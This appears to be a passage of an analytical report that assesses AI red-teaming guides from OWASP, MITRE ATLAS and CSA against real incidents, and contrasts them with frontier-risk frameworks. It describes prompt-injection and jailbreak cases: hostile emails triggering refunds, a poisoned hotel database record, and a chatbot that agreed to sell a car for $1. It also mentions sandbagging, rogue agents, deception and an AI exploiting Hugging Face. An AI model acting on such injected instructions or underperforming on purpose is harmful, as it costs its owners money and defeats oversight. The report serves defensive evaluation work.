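Lists also change faster than the products that cite them. Promptfoo's OWASP page still presents the 2025 list as current, although OWASP released a new edition in August 2026. According to Respan, a software vendor, the new edition reordered most entries. If an old preset labels a finding "LLM07", the insurer's developers could therefore look up the wrong advice.

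ATLAS maps go out of date even sooner. Gray Swan's *Atlas map* (2026), dated 13 February, gives its source as ATLAS "v4.1" from October 2025, with 14 tactics and 66 techniques. The release with 66 techniques was MITRE's version 5.0.0, which had 15 tactics. A larger release had replaced it in November 2025, three months before Gray Swan published the map.

The error affects Gray Swan's headline figure, which is direct coverage of 13 out of 14 tactics, or 93%. If the same 13 still counted, coverage would be 87% of the tactics in version 5.0.0 and 81% of the 16 in the November release. Gray Swan also reports direct coverage of 83% of "key" techniques, but only six of the 14 techniques for agents that MITRE had recently added. To its credit, it put that low figure beside the high ones. Six out of 14 is the most relevant figure for the insurer, because its assistant is an agent.

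The map also combines several products, including one for testing and one that protects a system in operation, so a customer who bought only the tests might get less than the map suggests. Other companies have also had trouble keeping up with ATLAS. ThreatConnect, which sells threat-analysis software, moved its product straight from ATLAS version 4.9.1 to 5.5.0. ATLAS is updated monthly, so a vendor's map that is accurate when it appears can be incomplete a few weeks later.

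The insurer could ask a seller for the date and version of the list, the number of attacks under each relevant entry, the route each attack took, and the results. A seller with good tests should already have this information.

### Contracts, audits and certificates

A contract that requires "testing in line with OWASP" leaves the same gaps as a coverage claim. The insurer could instead require tests for ASI01, ASI02 and ASI03 from the December 2025 agentic list, through both email and chat, with at least 59 attempts at every refund goal and full logs. To specify the defences a developer must build, it could also use OWASP's separate AI Security Verification Standard, whose version 1.0 contains testable controls and endorses no products.

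The guides are also used in certification. AIUC-1 is a certification standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). To get and keep a certificate, a company must undergo quarterly red teaming and a yearly review of its operational, legal and technical controls.

OWASP's *AIUC-1* (2026), a crosswalk from May, matches the requirements of the AIUC-1 standard with the ten risks in OWASP's agentic list. A certified company can look up which of these risks its controls address, and a company that starts from a risk can find the matching controls. OWASP also identified eight priority areas where AIUC-1 may need new or stronger requirements, including agent identity, containment of an agent while it runs, and proof of where its components came from. An agent certified under the May requirements could therefore still have weaknesses in these areas.

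The CSA lets companies display the AIUC-1 mark in its STAR Registry, a public list of the security controls that technology suppliers say they have. Cloud Security Alliance (2026) describes the mark as a sign of independent validation. The insurer may see the mark when buying software. For example, Cloud Security Alliance's *Listings for Alpharun* shows it for a firm that sells AI sales coaching to insurers, among others. The insurer should still ask which agent the testers attacked and when, because a supplier could change the underlying model the day after a quarterly test.

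The organisations behind this scheme have overlapping interests. AIUC certifies, audits and insures agents, while the CSA and MITRE are among the technical contributors to its standard. As the insurer, AIUC has a financial reason to want strict tests, since it may have to pay when a certified agent fails, but it also gains customers when companies find the certificate easy to get.

The CSA's STAR for AI scheme has two levels. A company reaches Level 1 by publishing its answers to a standard questionnaire (Cloud Security Alliance, 2025). Level 2 combines a scored version of those answers with a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. These levels can help a buyer learn how a supplier runs its business, but they don't show whether an attacker can obtain a refund by sending a hostile email.

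Auditors may still want evidence of test attacks. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* advises them to look for records of red teaming or penetration tests by independent specialists. The insurer's engagement report could meet that request, but a scan run by the insurer's own developers probably wouldn't. The CSA is also extending STAR for AI to cover large-scale dangers, such as the loss of human oversight, through an annex it planned to introduce in four phases between June 2026 and December 2027.

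HITRUST, which certifies organisations' information security, also cites an OWASP checklist and MITRE ATLAS as sources for a red-teaming requirement in its draft AI security certification. The draft cites the 2024 versions of both, so a company could meet the requirement as written using documents older than most of ATLAS's techniques for agents.

It is harder to say how many companies use the guides. Respan reports that auditors and large buyers treat OWASP's material as a baseline even though it isn't binding, but this is an observation, not a survey result. In one case, Milliman, a consulting firm that works with insurers, had the security company DeepKeep attack an agent it had built for itself, and used OWASP's agentic list to organise the risks. The testers found ways around even a well-intentioned guardrail. Thoughtworks' *MITRE ATLAS* (2026) is more cautious. In April the technology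 consultancy put ATLAS in its "Assess" category, which is for things worth a closer look, and not among those it recommends for general use.

Usage figures are easier to find for tools than for the guides. Webster and D'Angelo report in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that more than 350,000 developers have used their software and that 130,000 use it each month, but many of them may never have opened an OWASP guide.

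### Vendors as authors

Security companies help write the guides, and the guides increase demand for what those companies sell, as OWASP's solutions landscapes show. *AI Security Solutions Landscape for Agentic AI Q2 2026* (2026) maps open-source and commercial products to the stages of an agent's lifecycle, with input from industry and the community. *AI Security Solutions Landscape For AI and Agentic Red Teaming Q2 2026* (2026) followed in April and is the project's first landscape devoted to red teaming.

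In *OWASP Q2 2026 AI Update*, Modalavalasa (2026) praises the decision to publish separate landscapes. Modalavalasa is an active contributor to the OWASP project, and the article is on the website of Straiker, a security vendor that Modalavalasa points out is in all three landscapes. In *The OWASP AI Red Teaming Landscape*, published on the site of another vendor, Lasso Security, Dror (2026) uses the same document to argue that companies need "a New Security Stack". OWASP says it endorses no supporter, but a buyer could easily mistake a place in the landscape for a recommendation.

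Vendors can also draw conclusions that the guides don't support. Evolve Security sells penetration testing, and its *AIUC-1* cites OWASP's list of eight gaps in the certification standard as a reason companies must test continuously. But the gaps are missing controls, such as those on agent identity, and a company can't fill them by testing more often. Continuous testing may still be worth buying for other reasons, such as frequent model updates.

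The usual reply to such complaints is that vendors employ most of the people with the necessary knowledge. Without contributors such as Zenity, the guides would be less biased but probably much worse. OWASP also drew on contributors outside the vendors, and the more than 100 people and organisations that worked on its agentic list included independent researchers and companies that use AI. It opened the draft of its Manual to public comment for about three months.

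This is a good defence of the technical content, because a false claim about how an attack works would embarrass its author and competitors have good reason to point it out. OWASP's vendor criteria even warn buyers about sales practices some vendors rely on, such as opaque scores and promises of complete coverage. The defence is weaker for questions of emphasis, such as whether a company needs a special product for agents or only tighter permissions in its payment system. Vendors share an interest in recommending the product, and public comment may not correct that bias if people with a product to sell have more time to comment than people at an insurance company.

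Promptfoo's sale creates a different conflict of interest. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported on 9 March that OpenAI was buying the company and planned to build the technology into Frontier, OpenAI's platform for running AI agents. The sale gives a leading model supplier ownership of a tool that companies use to test its models and those of its competitors. By default, the tool also uses an OpenAI model to write the attacks and grade the replies.

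No evidence here suggests that OpenAI has biased the results. Webster and D'Angelo promised that Promptfoo would remain open source, and anyone can inspect the public code for unfair tests. A remote service that writes attacks is harder to inspect. To compare an OpenAI model with a rival, the insurer could run a fixed set of attacks on both, choose a grader from a third company and have people label a sample of the replies.

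Other testing companies are being bought too. According to Agent Security Index, Zscaler announced its purchase of SPLX in November 2025, Anaconda announced a deal for Enkrypt AI in August 2026, and CrowdStrike agreed to buy Dreadnode in November 2026. A tester that was independent when the insurer signed the contract may belong to a security vendor by the retest. The insurer could require its testers to disclose any change of ownership and any product they sell that would fix the problems they report. When a recommended fix is expensive, the insurer could also ask a second firm whether a cheaper one, such as a check in the payment system, would work as well.

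## How well the guides match real failures

A company might follow these guides because it believes that their categories cover real failures, that testers who use them find more flaws, or that systems suffer fewer breaches after such tests. These claims need different evidence, because one can be true without the others. A list could have a heading for every known incident and still not help testers find new flaws. Testers could also find dozens of flaws that no attacker would use.

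### The first Top 10 with incident data

Until 2026, OWASP ranked the risks in its Top 10 for LLM Applications using only the expert judgement of hundreds of practitioners. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, told ReversingLabs, a software security company, that the risks were purely theoretical when the first edition came out. He said 2026 was the first year with enough data to affect the ranking.

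For the August 2026 edition, the project collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. It built classifiers, programs that read each record and sort it by type of risk. Of these records, 6,639, or 86%, had enough detail to sort. These figures come from Wilson; OWASP's own announcement mentions only "thousands" of incidents. The vote counts for three-quarters of the final ranking and the incident data for one-quarter. According to ReversingLabs, the project's leaders didn't want a single noisy year of data to override the practitioners.

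Invicti, a security vendor, gives each risk's old and new positions in its guide to the new edition, *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026). The examples are for the insurer's assistant.

| 2026 | Risk | 2025 | Example at the insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | 1 | An email gets the assistant to order a refund |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | A customer sees someone else's claim |
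| 3 | Excessive agency | 6 | The assistant can pay refunds on any policy at any time |
| 4 | Supply chain | 3 | A software library behind the assistant contains malicious code |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | 4 | The contractor changes a deductible to $0 |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | 10 | One message sets off hundreds of costly searches |
| 7 | Misinformation | 9 | The assistant invents flood cover |
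| 8 | Hidden context exposure | 7, as system prompt leakage | The assistant reveals its refund rules |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | The search returns passages the customer has no right to see |
| 10 | Improper output handling | 5 | The website runs code that appears in a reply |

All ten categories from 2025 remain, although OWASP widened several. Unbounded consumption rose furthest, by four places. OWASP now stresses that an attacker can trigger very expensive computation while spending almost nothing, so limiting the number of requests is no longer enough.

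Excessive agency means giving a model more tools, permissions or freedom than its job requires. Invicti and a Zenity co-founder quoted by OWASP both report that the vote and the incidents supported its rise. Having both is useful because a rise based only on votes would be easier to dismiss, given that Zenity has a commercial interest in the subject and Wilson works for another security company, Exabeam (Constantin, 2026, *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is*).

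Larry Maccherone, founder of Lumenize, is sceptical of the ranking. He told ReversingLabs that an AI system needs a good deal of agency to find and repair its own faults, so restricting that agency could make the system less secure. This may be true of an agent that maintains software, but the insurer's assistant doesn't repair anything and would lose no useful ability if the payment system checked each refund.

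Practitioners ranked misinformation near the bottom, but it was near the top by number of incidents. OWASP attributes this to models now calling tools and writing code, so that a wrong answer more often leads to a wrong action. The choice of databases may also have contributed, because a database of AI harms can include only what someone noticed, and people notice a false answer when a customer complains about it. Even so, the insurer's plan gives false answers and bias only two of its fifteen testing days, and the reserve day would be well spent on them.

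### Why prompt injection has so few recorded incidents

Prompt injection would not have made the top ten on incident count alone. OWASP, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, explains that teams work hard to prevent it, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database.

If OWASP had simply averaged the two rankings with its three-to-one weights, prompt injection would not have finished first. It ranked first in the vote but eleventh at best by incidents, so it would score at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5, where lower is better. Sensitive information disclosure would score 2, since Invicti says the vote and the data fully agree on it, which presumably means it was second in both. OWASP must therefore have combined something finer than ranks, such as each risk's share of the votes, or let its explanation influence the result.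 Invicti treats the explanation as the main reason prompt injection stayed on top, while ReversingLabs reports that the fixed weights determined every position.

OWASP takes a low count as proof of effort but could have taken a high one as proof of danger, so its explanation could fit almost any count. A better test is whether attackers usually fail against well-defended systems, as they should if defences keep the count down.

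Much expert opinion suggests otherwise. Wilson told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Ariel Fogel of OWASP called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" in June 2026. Microsoft's red team also found that hostile text in outside content was the most reliable way to compromise agents.

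A narrower version of OWASP's explanation is more plausible. Teams may fail to stop the injection but limit what a fooled model can do, so nothing worth reporting happens. OWASP recommends such limits throughout the new edition. But excessive agency rose partly because of incidents, which suggests that many companies haven't yet set them.

Under-reporting could produce the same low count. Vulnerability databases mostly list flaws in products that many customers use, but the insurer's assistant has only one owner. If a stranger got a $150 refund by email, the insurer might never notice, and it would have little reason to publish the incident if it did. Even for ordinary software, the databases are incomplete. jericho.blog's *SQLi Disclosures and the Last Five Years (Transparent Statistics)* (2015) criticised a news story that reported a surge in one type of flaw, because the story's data came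 from CVE, which didn't promise to cover every public disclosure.

Under-reporting changes the ranking only if it affects some risks more than others. Suppose 1,000 prompt injections succeed in a year and 2% of them are recorded in an incident database, while 200 false answers cause harm and half of those are recorded. The database would then contain 20 prompt injections and 100 false answers, even though successful prompt injections were five times as common as harmful false answers.

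The count also depends on how classifiers treat an incident that fits several categories. Milliman's *Securing AI agents* (2026) describes a customer who told a Chevrolet dealership's chatbot to agree with anything and treat each reply as a binding offer. The chatbot agreed to sell a $58,000 car for $1. A classifier could reasonably label this prompt injection, because of the customer's instruction, or misinformation, because of the false price. If classifiers give each incident only one label and favour the consequence over the method, prompt injection will look rare.

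Under-reporting and classification seem at least as likely as strong defence to explain the low count, and all three may contribute. OWASP could learn more by having people reread a few hundred records and note how each attack began as well as what it caused. Until then, the insurer shouldn't take the low count as a reason to spend fewer days on email.

### What the categories cover

If prompt injection was eleventh or lower by count in the incident data, at least ten other kinds of incident were more common. OWASP's list has only nine other entries, so it must leave out at least one kind of incident that was more common in the data than prompt injection, which OWASP ranked first.

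Claw Times, a news site, reports that OWASP also mapped eight incidents from early 2026 to its LLM and agentic lists. OWASP chose the incidents itself, and at least one is an odd fit. In that case, attackers used Anthropic's Claude to help find and exploit weaknesses in Mexican government agencies. The AI was the attackers' tool, so a list of risks in AI applications would have given the agencies' testers little help.

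Microsoft's published cases allow a small check on MITRE ATLAS. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, describe five operations and label the methods with ATLAS or ATT&CK entries where possible:

- Testers placed malicious instructions as text on top of an image. The model usually refused such requests in writing but often complied when they were in the image. The ATLAS entry is prompt injection.
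- Testers jailbroke a model and connected it to speech software to build an automated scammer. The ATLAS entry is jailbreak.
- Testers played users in distress, including one who had lost a loved one and one who spoke of self-harm. The only ATLAS entry is for access to the model.
- Testers asked an image generator for scenes such as a secretary talking to a boss, without specifying gender. They sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the images by hand. Again, the only ATLAS entry is for access.
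- Testers uploaded a crafted video file to a service that used an outdated component, which could have let them reach internal resources. All the entries are from ATT&CK.

ATLAS described what went wrong in only two of the five cases. Microsoft chose all five to illustrate its lessons, so they aren't a representative sample. ATLAS has grown since, but by adding attacks, and two of the cases involved no attacker.

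### The McKinsey breach

In February 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into Lilli, the internal AI platform of the consulting firm McKinsey, in under two hours. Milliman's account takes its details from CodeWall, a security firm, not from McKinsey. The reported data include 46.5 million chat messages, 95 system prompts (the standing instructions given to a model) and the credentials of 57,000 users. Milliman says in one place that the breach exposed the messages and in another that the agent extracted them. The difference matters because an attacker may be able to read far more than they copy.

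The breach used an SQL injection, in which an attacker puts database commands into a field meant for plain text. The flaw was behind 22 endpoints (addresses where software accepts requests) that required no login. For decades, developers have been able to prevent SQL injection reliably by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately, so that the text never acts as a command. Jason Soroko of Sectigo told ReversingLabs that language models have no equivalent defence, because instructions and data share one channel. The breach is also a reason for caution about OWASP's explanation for the low count, because a well-known flaw with a good defence can still cause a very large incident.

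The guides differ in how likely they are to lead a tester to this flaw.

| Guide | Would it have led testers to the flaw? |
|---|---|
| OWASP's LLM Top 10 | Probably not. It has headings for the leaked messages and system prompts, but not for this way in |
| MITRE ATLAS and ATT&CK | Possibly. Both include attacks on public-facing applications, but neither gives test steps |
| OWASP's January 2025 guide | Probably, if the team carried out the system phase, which covers servers and databases |
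| The CSA guide | No. Huang leaves traditional application testing out of scope |
| A conventional penetration test | Very likely. SQL injection is a standard check |

Someone classifying incidents could put the breach under "sensitive information disclosure" and count it as covered, but a tester guided by that heading might spend a week asking the chatbot for other people's messages and never try the unprotected endpoints. The case supports usd AG's complaint that OWASP's vendor criteria neglect the websites and servers around the AI.

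The insurer's plan has the same gap. None of its fifteen testing days covers ordinary attacks on the website or database, so it depends on a separate penetration test that no one has ordered yet. That test should cover every endpoint the assistant's software uses, including any that the chat window never calls. It should also check whether an attacker could read or change the assistant's standing instructions in storage.

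### Whether guided testers find more

Bullwinkel and colleagues base their lessons on more than 80 operations, which covered over 100 products between 2021 and October 2024. ATLAS and ATT&CK gave the team a common way to describe attacks. However, Microsoft didn't compare testers who used a catalogue with testers who didn't, so the lessons don't show whether either catalogue helped testers find attacks.

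Several of the lessons favour choosing tests to suit the system over working through a list. Microsoft recommends starting with the harm an application could cause and working backwards to the attacks that could cause it. It also found that a model's abilities determine which attacks make sense. A small model may not understand instructions in an encoding such as base64, so testing that attack on it would probably waste time. A standard set of tests measures only harms that people have already defined, so a team also needs time to look for new ones.

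A catalogue of techniques could have suggested each step of one operation, but the testers had to see how the steps fitted together. They first used prompt injections in a less common language to discover a system's internal functions. They then hid instructions in outside content to get the model to write a script that called those functions, and ran the script to extract private user data.

Milliman's test, published in August 2026, was much smaller. Milliman built a fictional travel assistant that helped users book holidays in Cornwall. A filter made of written instructions checked whether each request was about travel. DeepKeep attacked the assistant through its public interface, without access to the code. It used an automated attacker to make many attempts and human researchers for the harder conversations.

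The filter checked the topic of a request but not its purpose. The assistant refused when a user asked for a beef stew recipe, but supplied the whole recipe when the user asked for a Python script to connect a hotel booking to a calendar, with a function that returned the recipe.

A second attack is closer to the insurer's problem with its policy folder. The owner of the cheapest hotel in Newquay added a false safety notice to the hotel's database record, claiming that competing hotels had lost their licences. When a user later asked an innocent question about rooms, the assistant recommended only that hotel. Checking the user's message could not have caught the attack, because the false notice was in the database.

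DeepKeep reported nine findings, which Milliman matched to six of the ten categories in OWASP's agentic list. The paper's summary overstates this as "virtually the entire OWASP taxonomy", though elsewhere the paper correctly describes it as "more than half". Four of the nine findings are classed as tool misuse, and two of those describe the same kind of change to the hotel database.

Some of the matches are loose. OWASP's agentic list has no entry for resource exhaustion, so a request that used up an outside service's quota went under tool misuse. An invented story about conflict between tourists and locals went under rogue agents. DeepKeep's stated aims were to test whether the assistant stayed on its subject, followed its own rules and kept internal information private, so the categories seem to have served mainly as labels. The exercise therefore can't show that OWASP's list helped the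 testers find anything.

It also shows the limits of testing only from outside. The "financial loss" finding is based on the assistant's statement that it had added a free night to a booking. The insurer's testers would check the dummy ledger before calling that a loss.

A fair comparison would give similar teams the same system and the same number of days, but give the guides to only some of them. The organisers would plant known flaws in the system. Judges who didn't know which team had written each report would count the serious flaws found, rather than the categories covered. The teams should also report flaws that nobody planted, because otherwise the trial would favour whichever guide the organisers had used to choose the planted ones.

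As a simpler test, the insurer could have its testers spend the first day listing attacks from the system diagram alone, then consult ATLAS and the OWASP guides and mark any attacks the guides add. If the report records which list each finding came from, the insurer will know a little more about how useful the guides are for its own system. One engagement won't be conclusive, and the same people will have made both lists, but the comparison takes almost no extra work.

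### Whether testing prevents breaches

The incident data can't show whether testing prevents breaches, because a count of incidents doesn't include the systems that had none. To estimate the effect, researchers would need breach rates for similar systems with and without testing. Even then, companies that pay for red teaming probably also have better permissions and more security staff, which would make testing look more effective than it is. They may also detect more of their breaches, which would make it look less effective.

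The best evidence from these engagements concerns individual flaws. After Microsoft's testers found the outdated video component, the service's developers updated it and moved it to an isolated environment without network access, which closed a real route for attackers. Nobody knows whether an attacker would have found the flaw first, but the effort of fixing it was small compared with the possible damage.

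Fixes to the model itself are less certain. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that a long enough prompt can elicit any output the model has some chance of producing. They therefore aim to make attacks cost more than they are worth, through repeated testing and repair. Microsoft used this method on its Phi-3 models. At the insurer, limiting total refunds would do more to make an attack unprofitable than making the model slightly more resistant.

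Milliman also tested a defence, DeepKeep's own firewall, which checked users' messages before they reached the assistant. It blocked 94% of attacks and wrongly blocked 4% of legitimate requests. If every attack had an independent 6% chance of getting through, an attacker who made 12 different attempts would get at least one past the firewall about 52% of the time. The firewall checked only what users typed, so it couldn't have stopped the hotel owner's false notice. These results come from one filter on a test system and don't show that the firewall would reduce breaches by 94%.

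Insurers of AI agents may eventually have better evidence. AIUC both certifies and insures agents, so it could compare the results of its required tests with later claims. If agents that did well had fewer claims than agents of the same kind that barely passed, the test results would help predict claims. This would not prove that testing reduced losses, because every certified company has to do the tests.

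## How these guides differ from frontier-risk guidance

A frontier-risk evaluation tests whether a highly capable model could cause or enable severe harm, whatever product it is used in. The companies that train such models do most of this testing, and a few government bodies also do some. Even if the insurer fixed every flaw its testers found, it would still need this kind of evaluation to learn whether the language model it rents could help someone make a chemical weapon.

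### The frontier documents

Twelve AI developers appear in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Microsoft and NVIDIA are among them, so the makers of PyRIT and garak work on both kinds of testing. Five sources give a fair picture of current frontier guidance:

- Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect on 8 July. Two of its four thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons. The third concerns AI systems in a position to commit sabotage that makes a global catastrophe more likely, and the fourth concerns AI that automates research.
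- OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, version 2, dates from April 2025. It tracks biological and chemical abilities, hacking, and the ability of AI to improve AI. In August 2026 OpenAI said it would revise the framework.
- Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, version 3.1, dates from 17 April 2026. It sets Critical Capability Levels for the most serious threats. According to the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the new version adds Tracked Capability Levels, which prompt an assessment and protections earlier, once a risk becomes significant.
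- The safety and security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is for providers of the most capable general-purpose models. It names four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signing is voluntary, but the duties in the AI Act that it helps providers meet are not.
- The UK AI Security Institute, the government body behind the Inspect tool, tests frontier models and their safeguards, sometimes before release. It isn't a regulator and can't block a model.

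The companies don't agree on which dangers belong in a framework. OpenAI tracks hacking, but none of Anthropic's four thresholds covers it. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that the company deals with persuasion outside its framework, while the EU code counts manipulation among its four main risks. A company can still act on a danger for which it has no threshold. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of the model's hacking ability, as Epoch AI recounts in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026).

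### Seven points of difference

| Point | OWASP, MITRE and CSA guides | Frontier guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Object tested | Mainly an application and whatever it connects to | A model, in any product that might use it |
| Who causes the harm | Usually an outside attacker, sometimes an honest user or the model | A malicious user, a thief who copies the model, or the model itself |
| Who suffers it | The application's owner and customers | The public, including people who have never used the product |
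| Access needed | Test accounts, standing instructions and logs | Often a version of the model without its usual safeguards |
| Effort to bring out ability | Enough to find working attacks in the agreed days | As much as a determined criminal group might make |
| Threshold | Whatever the owner decides | A level of ability that the developer describes in advance |
| Decision | Fix the flaw or accept the risk | Add safeguards, restrict the model, delay it or stop |

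OWASP's January 2025 guide profiles an unnamed company that measures eight kinds of cyber risk. The company separates risks to third parties, such as automated attacks on other people's computers, from risks to application developers, such as prompt injection. The community guides mostly cover risks to application developers.

The scale of harm is also very different. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. The insurer's assistant would have to pay a billion improper refunds of $200 each to lose $200 billion.

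Frontier frameworks also cover theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Someone who stole them could run the model without the supplier's filters or monitoring. The insurer never holds the weights, so its testers cannot check how well the supplier protects them.

#### Access and effort

Frontier-risk evaluators use the term "elicitation" for bringing out a model's full ability. They may switch off its refusals, give it tools, let it reason at length or train it further on the task. When a model fails a frontier test, they have to ask whether a criminal with more time would have got it to succeed. The insurer's testers rarely need elicitation, since one email that obtains a refund is enough for a finding.

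As with the refund email, the number of tries matters. A model that can break into a certain system 2% of the time would almost certainly fail a single test, but an attacker with 100 independent tries would have about an 87% chance of getting in. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the April 2025 version, OpenAI treats any one-time measurement of ability as a lower bound. Similarly, under the EU code, providers should match the elicitation that realistic misusers could manage, and should guard against a model that deliberately underperforms.

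Developers don't always meet this standard. Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as producing several answers and keeping the best (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic judged the risk of seriously underestimating its models to be low.

A test that finds no problem is weak evidence of safety in both kinds of work, for the same statistical reason, but the consequences of a mistake differ. If the insurer's testers miss an attack, one company may lose money, whereas a developer that underestimates a model's capabilities may release the model to millions of people without the safeguards it needs.

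#### Thresholds

A model crosses Anthropic's first weapons threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. The second threshold covers new weapons that might do as much harm as COVID-19. A model crosses it if a well-funded team could use the model instead of recruiting one of the few hundred or so specialists it would otherwise need.

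Anthropic would consider its threshold for automated research crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubled in speed, probably because of automation. For example, if computing power and better methods together normally gave a ninefold gain in a year, doubling the speed would give two years' gains in one, or 81-fold.

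These definitions still leave a lot to judgement. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. In February 2026 it reported that ruling out that a model had crossed an earlier version of the research threshold was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. OpenAI's framework doesn't describe its capability tests in detail either, as *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out. The community guides, by contrast, include dozens of tests but give no guidance on which results are acceptable.

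#### The decision that follows

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company couldn't rule out a Critical level of hacking ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. A model can reach that level by finding unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and building working attacks on them without human help, or by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal.

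OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules. Eleven days later, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had also stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. The two reasons were the Astra result and an incident in which OpenAI's AI, though not Astra, had exploited Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

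OpenAI paused Astra because it couldn't rule out the danger, without waiting for proof. An application tester, by contrast, usually demonstrates a flaw before reporting it. The pause didn't keep Astra off the market for long. By November, the testing firm Artificial Analysis was publishing results for a released version, GPT-6.2 Astra.

Crossing a threshold doesn't always force a company to stop. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says early versions of Anthropic's policy committed it to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place in time. The February 2026 rewrite separated what Anthropic will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace. It says it remains free to pause whenever it thinks best.

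Every three to six months, Anthropic must now publish a Risk Report explaining why the benefits of its models justify the risks. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the final decision. They need approval from the board and a separate trust only when an important part of the argument is that other companies' models pose the danger anyway. The head of payments at the insurer can make the equivalent decision about the refund tool in an afternoon.

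### Both methods on the insurer's assistant

Suppose the insurer completes its engagement while the supplier evaluates the model underneath. The results below are invented.

| Question | Engagement on the assistant | Evaluation of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Can a stranger obtain a refund by email? | Yes, in 5% of tries. The insurer adds a check to the payment system | Not tested |
| Could the model help a science graduate make a chemical weapon? | Not tested | Yes, with its refusals switched off. The supplier adds filters |
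| Can users get past those filters? | Not tested | Rarely, in the supplier's own chat product |
| Does the model cause harm when nobody attacks it? | Some false answers about cover | Occasional deception in simulated office work |

The insurer's testers wouldn't fill the gap in the second row by asking the chat window for help with a weapon. Even a long run of refusals might come from the insurer's own topic filter, the supplier's filter, the model's training or the model's lack of knowledge, and the testers couldn't tell which. Only a lack of knowledge would still protect the public if someone stole the weights.

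The supplier's evaluation would be just as unhelpful for the refund problem. A model with no dangerous knowledge could still follow instructions in a stranger's email, and the insurer would keep losing money because of a link between its mailbox and its payment system that the supplier has never seen.

Some things fall outside both exercises. The supplier tested its filters in its own product, but the insurer may reach the model through a cloud provider with different settings. The simulated office also had no refund tool. The results of one exercise can also affect the other. If the supplier restricted the model after a worrying evaluation, the insurer might have to switch to another model at short notice and repeat its tests.

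### Where the two kinds of testing overlap

The OWASP guide mentions chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms in passing, when it says that STRIDE, a threat-modelling method from conventional software security, doesn't cover them. Its model-phase checklist has no item on such weapons but has eight on technical harm, including whether the model can write exploits (working attacks on software flaws), discover new flaws and support a cyberattack.

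Frontier evaluators test for the same abilities but draw different conclusions. If the insurer's assistant wrote an exploit for a customer, the testers could report that a customer-service tool had acted outside its intended use, and adding a filter might fix the problem. If the underlying model could reliably write such exploits against well-defended systems, its developer might have to restrict it everywhere. OWASP doesn't say how difficult the exploit has to be, or when the ability becomes too dangerous for any product.

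OWASP also publishes a separate series of reports that measure what models can do for an attacker. The first, *LLM Exploit Generation v1.0* (2025), tested GPT-4o and Claude on five hacking tasks and examined attacks on Juice Shop, a deliberately vulnerable web application. DeepSeek models that the team ran locally failed the preliminary tasks.

OWASP's *LLM Exploit Generation Guide 2.0* (27 October 2026) compares human-guided and autonomous AI attacks on live targets in terms of success, human effort, cost, guardrails and practical limitations. Both methods reduced but did not eliminate the expertise an attacker needs. The autonomous agents often produced noisy, repetitive activity, while human-guided attacks could be quieter.

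This is the closest OWASP comes to a frontier-risk evaluation. If some expertise is still necessary, the AI systems OWASP tested seem to fall short of OpenAI's Critical level, which requires them to work without human help. But this conclusion depends on how hard the testers tried to bring out each model's ability, and a newer model could change it. The finding about noise is more immediately useful to the insurer, whose security staff can look for repeated failed requests.

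Frontier companies need the kind of skill OWASP describes when they test safeguards. Once a model has a dangerous ability, the case for releasing it depends on how well its filters resist jailbreaks. Anthropic wants its internal red team to become better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find weaknesses. A tester experienced in long hostile conversations would be useful for this work, although the filters would have to meet a much stricter standard than the insurer's chatbot does for rude replies.

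The guides for agents overlap less with frontier guidance. OWASP's agentic Top 10 includes rogue agents, which may act harmfully on their own initiative. In the CSA guide, Huang warns that an agent may reach its goal in a way its developers didn't anticipate, but leaves out wider societal and policy implications. Governance staff are a secondary audience for the guide and may receive the red team's report.

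Catalogues of attack techniques also describe autonomy poorly. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking. All 13,873 recorded actions matched entries in MITRE's ATT&CK. But the most dangerous attackers differed from the rest in having built systems in which an AI agent linked the stages of an attack and decided what to do next, and ATT&CK had no entry for that.

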